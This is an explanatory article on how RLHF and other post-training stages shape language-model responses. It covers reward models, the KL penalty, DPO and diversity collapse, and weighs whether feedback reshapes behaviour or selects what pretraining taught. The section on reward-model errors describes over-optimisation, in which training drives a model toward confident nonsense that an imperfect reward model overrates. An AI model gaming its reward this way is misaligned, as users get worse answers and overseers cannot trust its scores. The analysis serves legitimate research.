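# Does RLHF condition how language models respond? Its sources, its uses and its distortions

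## How a text predictor is trained into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers first train the model to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Everything they do to the model afterwards is called post-training, which includes RLHF. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. People have since attributed to it much of an assistant's recognisable manner, including its readiness to answer, its stock phrases and its flattery. It remains disputed whether these traits come from RLHF or from the text and examples used in the rest of the model's training.

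### One request, two models

OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). To show the difference, OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth.

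GPT-3 continued the text as it had been trained to do. A base model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and pretraining adjusts those probabilities to match real documents. A bare line asking for an explanation of the moon landing could come from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is usually another item. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage. GPT-3 may well have learned the facts about the moon landing, but the request alone did not make an answer the most likely continuation.

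A base model may also answer correctly and then fail to stop. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show one that answers "What is 2+2?" with "Four", adds a remark about differentiating it, and then produces a passage in Chinese about catching up with light. After post-training, the model replies with one short sentence.

The contrast is smaller with recent models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose base training includes instructions and worked reasoning. These are added in "midtraining", a stretch of 100 billion tokens after the main pretraining run. Such a base model might answer the moon-landing request without further help, so comparing models before and after post-training can understate how much instruction-following the developers have trained into them.

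### The training stages

Pretraining takes most of the time and compute. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Base training for their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days in total, while post-training took about nine. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's training after pretraining used under 2% of the compute and data that pretraining did.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is still trained to predict the next token, but the documents are now example responses to requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote such demonstrations for InstructGPT. The model learns from these demonstrations to follow a question with an answer. Lambert points out that SFT gives the model a specific response to copy, whereas training on preferences works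 on whole responses and also gives it examples of what to avoid.

To collect these preferences, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine responses to a prompt and asked them to rank the responses. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Such data therefore record a tendency in a particular group of people who often disagree.

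The pairs then serve to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A, a plain account of the moon landing, scores 1.5, and B, an account full of jargon, scores 0.4. From the difference of 1.1, the formula gives A a 75% chance of being the labeller's choice. Training lowers the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the choice the labeller made. With these scores the loss is 0.29 if the labeller chose A and 1.39 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Adding 100 to both scores would still give 75%, because the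 formula uses only the difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

In the reinforcement-learning stage the model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the weights, the model's internal parameters, to make high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity it raises for a response y to a prompt x is

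$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model as it stood after SFT. The subtracted term, averaged over the model's responses, is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another), and β sets its strength. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the charge is 0.23 points of reward. A small β makes departures cheap.

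Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements, and too much training against its score produces responses that score well but that people do not like. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason that would hold even for a perfect reward model. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, so where labellers split three to one, the model would always give the majority's choice. Adding the penalty makes the best solution the starting model's distribution, reweighted by reward.

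### Variants on the recipe

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a language model on preference pairs with a simple loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It scores a response by how much more probable the model makes it than a fixed reference copy does. DPO puts the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until it predicts the recorded choices. The reference copy also restrains the model in place of the KL penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

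Developers can also have a second language model compare the responses instead of a person, which is cheaper and passes that model's preferences on to the one being trained. Some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's Instruct version came from GPT judges. For arithmetic, code and other tasks with a checkable result, developers can replace judges with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

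*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models stage by stage. The table compares the training recipe for the "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, with the 2022 recipe.

| Stage | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by contractors | About 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models |
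| Preferences | About 33,000 prompts, with responses ranked by contractors; separate reward model | About 200,000 response pairs; DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts; reward-model score with a KL penalty | About 105,000 prompts; verifiable rewards, no KL penalty |

The recipe in the right-hand column consists of SFT, a preference stage without reinforcement learning, and a reinforcement-learning stage whose main signal is an automatic check. None of these stages is RLHF in the 2022 sense. People often call all of post-training "RLHF", but a finding about one of these models may concern a stage in which no human judged anything. The Allen Institute also released "RL-Zero" versions, which go straight from the base model to training on verifiable rewards, so researchers can test reinforcement learning without the stages that normally precede it.

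### Two senses of "conditioning"

The claim that RLHF conditions a model can mean two things, and arguments about it sometimes switch between them. In probability theory, conditioning a distribution means restricting it to the cases that fit some evidence. Suppose that of every 100 web pages containing the moon-landing request, 60 continue with another request, 30 with an answer and 10 with something else. Suppose also that the word "Answer:" comes right after the request on 3 of the 60 pages, 27 of the 30 and none of the 10. If a user adds that word to the request, only these 30 pages still fit, and 27 of them give an answer. The chance of an answer rises from 30% to 90%, while the proportions among the 27 remaining answers stay the same.

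*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning the model on a certain sequence of tokens existing in the world. The model then predicts what would accompany that sequence. The paper notes that a prompt can only provide evidence about what could show up in the data. A prompt stating that its author is an expert conditions the model on a text containing that statement, and many such texts are not written by experts.

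In psychology, conditioning means shaping behaviour by reward and punishment. Reinforcement learning is closer to this. The trainer samples a response, scores it and changes the weights so that similar responses become more or less frequent. The resulting model need not match any subset of the pretraining documents. One answer may become a hundred times more likely than another that began equally probable, because it scores higher.

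The two senses may still overlap. Hubinger and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, can condition the pretrained distribution much as a prompt does, and Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence that updates a prior. But Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well the predictive account fits RLHF. The mathematical equivalence does not settle the question, because a reward can favour responses that were extremely rare before fine-tuning.

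Prompting and training differ in practice, whichever description is right. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a rudimentary assistant that researchers made in 2021 by prompting alone, placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Two members of the InstructGPT team competed to find the best such prefix for GPT-3, with an hour each to try. Labellers preferred GPT-3 with the winning prefix to GPT-3 without it, and preferred the SFT model to both. A prefix affects responses only while it is in the prompt, whereas training changes the weights, so its effect is present for every user and every prompt. A user's instructions can only act on the model as trained. From here on, "response conditioning" means this lasting change in a model's response distribution, the probabilities of its possible responses.

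Karouzos and colleagues tried to undo one such change, the similarity of the Think models' answers, without altering the weights. They made the models skip their written reasoning to test whether that format kept the answers alike. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the variety of the answers barely changed, which suggests that the similarity comes from the weights.

### Three questions in one

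"Is RLHF the source?" bundles together questions that can have different answers. Imagine an assistant that opens its replies by praising the user's question.

If an assistant often opens its replies with a compliment such as "great question", there are three separate questions about how training produced the habit. The first is which stage changed how often the model does it. Researchers can answer this by sampling from the model after each stage and counting the compliments, provided that the developer has released the intermediate versions. The second is where the model learned the phrase. It is common in interviews and panel discussions, so the base model could probably produce it already, though the SFT examples may have contained it as well. The third is which signal made the compliment more frequent instead of less. The labellers or an AI judge may have liked it, or the writers of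 the demonstrations may have had the habit themselves. Counting cannot answer this third question, so researchers need a second training run with the signal changed and everything else held fixed.

If a model began using a complimentary phrase more often during reinforcement learning because labellers liked compliments, but had already learned the phrase from web text, then RLHF caused the shift and determined its direction but did not teach the behaviour. There is also no general answer to which training stage causes a change. Karouzos and colleagues found that two Olmo 3 lines with the same order of stages but different data lost most of their variety at different points.

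Three views dominate the literature. The first is that optimising for feedback reshapes the responses, because it concentrates probability on a few kinds of answer and can create habits that the starting model hardly showed. The second is that feedback selects behaviour learned in pretraining. One version of this view is the persona selection model, in which post-training refines one of the many characters that a base model can simulate. The third is that the training examples matter more than the algorithm, so changing the data alters the outcome more than changing the method does. These views conflict less than they seem to, since the second mostly concerns where the content of responses comes from and the first mostly concerns what optimisation does to that content.

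### Measuring variety and success

Much of the evidence concerns diversity collapse, the loss of variety among responses to the same prompt. One measure of variety is entropy, the sum of −p log p over all possible responses. Four equally probable responses have an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. But two wordings of the same idea count as different responses, so a model can have high entropy while making the same point every time.

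To compare responses by meaning, researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then average the distance over all pairs of responses. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings coincide. They also computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct responses the 16 amount to, from 1 if all are alike to 16 if none resembles another.

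The choice of measure can reverse the finding. On story-writing prompts, the Think model's word sequences were far more varied than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23), but its stories were much closer in meaning (a semantic distance of 0.20 against 0.54). Semantic distance measures how similar responses are but doesn't identify which viewpoints have been lost. Some loss of variety is also welcome, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. For tasks with a known solution, Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses alone.

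Such tasks allow a more direct test, which compares pass@1 with pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt therefore scores 50% on one attempt and nearly 100% on sixteen. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the others scores 60% in both cases, so it has a higher pass@1 than the first model but a much lower pass@16.

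This reversal occurs in real models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the Think version of Olmo 3 beat the Instruct version with one attempt per problem, 87.7% to 81.2%, but lost with sixteen, 95.7% to 98.2%. The one-attempt scores matter to someone who reads a single answer, while the sixteen-attempt scores matter where a test suite or a proof checker can pick out a successful attempt.

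## The view that optimising for feedback reshapes the responses

Some researchers attribute the sameness of assistants' responses to the quantity that RLHF maximises. On this view, a developer with unlimited computing power, clean data and a flawless training algorithm would still get a narrow range of responses, because the highest-scoring distribution is narrow. The argument depends on a short algebraic derivation of this distribution.

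### Reward without a penalty

Suppose first that developers train a model only to maximise average reward. The two accounts of the moon landing had rewards of 1.5 and 0.4, so a model that gives each of them half the time earns 0.95 on average. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second account to the first always adds 0.011 to the average, so the average is highest when the model gives the first account every time. This would be true even if the rewards were 1.5 and 1.49. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the probability can be split among them in any way, but every other response has a probability of zero.

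Korbak and colleagues add that wider exploration would not prevent this, because the optimum would be the same even if training sampled every possible text evenly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which maximising a reward made the output less fluent and less varied. They also consider the objection that someone who asks for a translation wants only the best one. They reply that the full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw on many outputs can do better.

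### The best distribution under a penalty

With the KL penalty included, and with π₀ standing for the starting model, training on a fixed prompt maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The reward r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution:

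$$q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting Z·q(y) in place of the denominator gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and q are the same, so J is largest when π = q. This best distribution is the starting distribution with each probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The derivation does not depend on PPO or any other algorithm, so every method that maximises J has the same target.

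Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely at the start and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference means a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by e^0.405, or 1.5, so A's probability becomes 60%, the same as its share of the raters. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and A's probability becomes about 98%.

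The table checks these two optima against other ways of dividing the probability, with B's reward set at zero.

| Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.020 | **0.223** | 0.241 |
| 98.3% | 0.399 | 0.607 | −0.208 | **0.338** |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.336 |

Raising the share of A from 60% to 98.3% increases the reward by 0.16. At β = 1 the penalty rises by 0.59, which outweighs the gain, but at β = 0.1 it rises by only 0.06. At β = 0.1, a model that always gave A would still do slightly worse than one that kept B at 1.7%, so the penalty prevents total collapse but lets the model come very close to it.

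### Counting the same evidence ten times

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. In the example, the raters' three-to-two preference is evidence for A. At β = 1, the target multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 once. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 ten times, as if ten independent panels had each favoured A by three to two, although the developer consulted only one.

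In their derivation, Korbak and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 1 and remark that any other value can be absorbed into the reward. The algebra is correct, but the rescaled reward then counts as the evidence. A developer who chooses β = 0.1 is therefore treating the raters' preferences as ten times stronger than their choices implied. So the Bayesian reading does not by itself guarantee a varied model. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's variety, while later authors use the same formula to explain why variety disappears, differing mainly in how small they take β to be.

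The formula reproduces conditioning in the strict sense of probability theory in one special case. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never swear. Its target distribution removes every response that contains a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A developer could get the same distribution by discarding each unacceptable response and sampling again. Graded rewards also change the relative probabilities of acceptable responses, and a small β magnifies those changes.

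Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers y to the alternative, then the best distribution under RLHF or DPO satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. With raters split 80–20 and β at 0.1, the majority's response gets 99.9999%. Their own example is a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, which splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four policies. If the rewards matched those shares and the starting model favoured none of the four, the target at β = 0.1 would give the leading policy over 99.99%, although 45% of people chose another.

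*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response that was possible at the start keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but a probability above zero can still be as low as one in a million, and no user would notice that such a rare response was still possible.

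Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the penalty's use of a single weight, β, for two terms. One term rewards entropy, and so variety, and the other rewards responses that were likely under the starting model. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the starting model therefore also lowers the reward for variety. To test this explanation, they gave the two terms separate weights and trained models on the same preference data with different entropy weights. As the entropy weight rose, the responses to a prompt differed more in meaning and disagreed with one another more often. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the model trained with equal weights, which is ordinary DPO, was worse calibrated than the starting model, and moderately higher entropy weights reversed this decline. Since the data stayed the same, these differences come from the objective, which is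 good evidence that the objective can cause narrowing, though the experiments used DPO on 7-billion-parameter models and not full RLHF.

Some of the narrowing may be desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Favouring the majority gives better answers when raters differ because some of them misread a response, but it suppresses the minority's views when raters differ because they hold different views. The reward model receives the same record of choices in both cases.

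### What decides how narrow the target is

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and gives the odds between any two responses a and b:

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this ratio to study the shape of the target distribution. The relative probability of two responses grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that start out equally likely makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable.

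When the better of two responses is also the rarer one, β determines which is more probable after optimisation. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a response with a reward of 0.75 started with a probability of about 1.7%, and a response with a reward of 1 started at about 0.26%. The formula makes the two equally probable at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the response with the lower reward ended up more probable at β = 0.15, and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10. The two are close to equally probable only in a narrow range around β = 0.132, and with thousands of good responses no single β could balance them all.

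Researchers often explain the loss of variety differently, by the direction in which the KL divergence is measured. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's responses, and textbooks say that fitting a model with this "reverse" KL divergence favours a single peak of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the model is too simple to cover several peaks, as when a single bell curve has to approximate two. A flexible enough model can match a target with any number of peaks. They also find that measuring the divergence in the other direction does not reliably restore variety, and that the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the starting probabilities matter more.

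The title of their paper is therefore stronger than the mathematics supports. They show that some values of β give targets with several peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) goes further by constructing a reward for which the optimum exactly reproduces a chosen two-peaked distribution. Narrow responses come from the rewards and penalty strengths that developers commonly choose, and the general form of the objective does not require them.

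### Equal rewards keep rare answers rare

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential in the odds formula is e⁰ = 1, so they keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β. This is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically scores 1 and every wrong answer 0.

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by a familiar method 20% of the time, by an unusual method 0.2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the weight of each correct method by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling. The familiar method rises to about 99%, the unusual one to about 1%, and wrong answers almost vanish. Both methods become about five times as likely, but the familiar one is still 100 times as common as the other. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that a correct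 response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. In this example, the familiar method gains 79 percentage points and the unusual method gains 0.8.

Samples from this model vary much less than before, but only because the wrong answers have gone. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the objective leaves their relative proportions unchanged, including any imbalance the starting model acquired in earlier training. So if researchers find that equally rewarded correct answers become less varied during reinforcement learning, the shape of the target distribution cannot be the reason.

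### When training departs from the target

GX-Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed. Across a range of β values and random seeds, in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which was more likely at the start, but some settled on 2, an outcome the formula rules out at any β.

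Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain mode collapse by how training proceeds. In their simplified model without a KL penalty, the push on each outcome is its current probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose outcomes A and B have probabilities of 30% and 20% and both have a reward of 1, while the remaining 50% goes to wrong answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. A's push is 0.15 and B's is 0.10. A's lead grows although A is no better, and the larger lead increases its next push. The advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear, which slows the process but doesn't restore the balance.

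Sinha and colleagues also tested this on a grid with several equally good regions. A common reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), put most of its probability on one of them. Adding a KL penalty pulls the ratio of A to B back towards its starting value, but only weakly when β is small.

Sampling adds a further bias. In the formula, every correct response is rewarded, but in practice a response is rewarded only if the model produces it. In 100 attempts at the geometry problem, the familiar method is almost certain to appear, while the unusual one has about an 18% chance. If the unusual method never appears, training reinforces only the familiar one. Gai and colleagues prove that a correct response that was likelier at the start is at least as likely to gain probability as a correct response that was less likely.

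These results count against the claim that the objective determines the outcome regardless of the algorithm, since the update rule and chance in sampling can produce more collapse than the objective requires. On this evidence, reinforcement learning still contributes to the collapse, through both what developers optimise and how they optimise it.

Training can also fall short of a narrow target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts from real users, using scores from a reward model. Under GRPO, the average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8, while the distance in meaning between responses fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error, and variety in wording increased. These results are nothing like the 99.9999% of the two-response formula, though earlier training may already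 have narrowed the model.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain how real training approaches its target. They cite evidence that average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. A developer has to stop somewhere along this curve, and Gai and colleagues note that stopping early preserves variety but often lowers accuracy on the first attempt. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but not how far a released model has moved.

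### Errors in the reward model

So far the reward has stood for what raters prefer, but a reward model also makes errors, and the exponential magnifies them as much as it magnifies real preferences. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the target at β = 1 makes that response 2.7 times as likely as it should be relative to the others. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

Suppose a string of confident nonsense has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model, and the reward model scores it two points too high, though it deserves the same reward as every other response. At β = 0.1, the target distribution multiplies its odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, giving it 99.8% of the probability. Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation, and the InstructGPT team added a KL penalty to reduce it. A stronger penalty limits how much one error can change the model,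 but it also limits how much the model can learn from accurate scores.

Some errors begin with the raters who judge the responses. Korbak and colleagues note that developers choose the raters, write their guidelines and set their pay, and that each choice can bias the reward. Most RLHF studies up to 2022 recruited raters only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in one study that Korbak and colleagues cite, and 63% of the time in another.

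One way to look for over-optimisation is to score the responses with a second reward model not used in training, as GX-Chen and colleagues did in their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. Under GRPO, the second model's average score rose from 1.17 to 1.32, so at least part of the improvement carried over. Under another algorithm, RLOO, the training reward rose further, to 15.6, but the second model's score reached only 1.28. The difference between 1.32 and 1.28 is smaller than the margin of error, so it is at most a hint that the extra training reward did not improve the responses.

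Reward-model error strengthens the case that RLHF creates new habits, because it can lead a model to often give a response that no rater asked for and that the starting model almost never gave. The raters may have judged sensibly, and the fault may lie in the score that the reward model learned from their judgements. A narrow distribution is then worse than it looks in the two-response example, since the favoured response may not even be the majority's choice.

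### Reweighting the starting model

The target multiplies starting probabilities, so a response that was impossible at the start remains impossible. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on another class of generative models, proves that the target covers exactly the same outputs as the starting distribution. This seems to count against RLHF as a source of behaviour, and is one reason some researchers think feedback mostly selects from what pretraining taught.

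The restriction excludes almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability, however small. At β = 0.1, a response with one chance in a billion and a reward three points above the rest would dominate the target, because the higher reward multiplies its probability relative to the others by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. A user could have sampled from the starting model for years without seeing that response, so they would reasonably call it new.

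Sampling limits what RLHF can bring out more tightly than the formula does. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million attempts, and training cannot reward a response that never appears. Training can still reach a rare response in stages, if similar responses score well, become more common and make the rare one more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the subject, notes that the starting model is often the one that SFT produced. Some of what feedback selects may therefore come from SFT rather than pretraining.

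## The view that feedback selects behaviour learned in pretraining

A base model gives almost any string of tokens some probability, so every response that RLHF makes common was possible beforehand. Researchers who favour the selection view make the stronger claim that a model learns during pretraining how to explain, refuse, apologise and flatter, and that post-training mostly determines which of these it does when a user writes to it. They have stated this claim in three ways, which lead to different predictions.

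### Three versions of the claim

The oldest version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after they turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a strong assistant by supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). On this view, the content of a response comes from pretraining, and a small number of examples should be enough to teach its style.

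Hubinger and colleagues discuss the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that a model still predicts text after RLHF, but as if it had learned something about where the text comes from. They compare the pretraining data to the view from a camera. The model has access only to the documents and must infer what state of the world produced them.

Suppose a base model gives a 10% chance that a request comes from a helpdesk transcript and a 90% chance that it comes from a forum, and a certain courteous reply has a probability of 20% in the transcript and 1% on the forum. If fine-tuning on that reply works like evidence of the source, the chance that the request comes from a helpdesk transcript rises from 10% to 69%. All other behaviour typical of helpdesks, such as asking whether the customer needs anything more, then becomes more likely, although no one trained the model to do this.

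Marks and colleagues describe the third version, the persona selection model, in terms of character. To predict what a person will write next, a model has to represent that person's beliefs, aims and manner, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. For any training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

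The three versions explain differently why an assistant might compliment its users' questions. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, the compliment is a matter of style, and a few examples should be enough to add or remove it. Under the conditioning hypothesis and the persona selection model, compliments can appear even if raters never rewarded them directly, because raters rewarded warmth and warm people also pay compliments. The conditioning hypothesis is stricter than the persona selection model because it requires the trained model's responses to match the pretraining distribution given some piece of evidence. Under the persona selection model, training can change the character as well as select it, so some findings count against only the conditioning hypothesis.

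### Comparing two models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for where post-training changes a model's choice of words. They gave 1,000 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, and recorded its most probable token at each step. They then gave the base model the same request and the chat model's response up to a given point, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

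The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In one response, the two models mostly agreed on the key answer, "Chihuahua", and the details of the dog's weight and length. The disagreements were mostly over words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember". Lin and colleagues take this as direct evidence that knowledge comes from pretraining and style from tuning.

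They found similarly few disagreements, involving mostly the same words, in two other pairs of models whose tuned versions had gone through SFT without RLHF. So whatever the measurement shows about post-training isn't specific to RLHF.

The test also makes the base model look more like the chat model than it is, because the base model always receives the chat model's earlier words. A base model that reads "Thank you for asking! The" can continue fluently, but it would seldom have begun that way. In a response of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose, and any of them can change everything after it. For example, a response that opens with "Sorry" continues very differently from one that opens with "Sure". The two models differed most in the first few tokens, which influence the most text. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore make a large difference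 to the user, which the word "superficial" obscures.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If a base model can already behave like an assistant, a good prompt should bring out that behaviour. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, containing general instructions and three sample exchanges. They compared it with a template that only marks where the request ends and the answer begins. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored responses to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the averages over all six scores.

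| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With three examples, the smallest Llama model closed most of the gap with its tuned version, and the other two models slightly outperformed theirs. Lin and colleagues modelled the style of these examples on the structured, polite answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they had noticed people preferred. The examples included an engaging restatement of the question, a numbered list and a friendly summary. They suggest that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from its reward model. The experiment shows that a base model can copy an assistant's style from three examples, but not that it would have adopted that style without them.

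The result also held up only partly on *MT-Bench*, a set of two-turn conversations that made up just 8% of the URIAL test set. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that base models with the URIAL prompt did fairly well on the first turn, but all fell short of their tuned versions except Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn, the base models did significantly worse than the tuned models, perhaps because each of the three samples stops after one exchange. Lin and colleagues themselves advise that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning.

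In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether a base model could produce the same responses as its tuned counterpart, not just score well. They used 434 questions on disputed subjects and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information. They measured similarity as the number of different words two responses share, divided by the total number of different words across both. On average, two Llama 2 Chat responses to the same open-ended request had a similarity of 0.34.

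With the best prompt, the base model's responses had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's on the open-ended requests. On the disputed questions the similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.36 among the chat model's own responses. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures useful behaviour of the base model but does not extend it.

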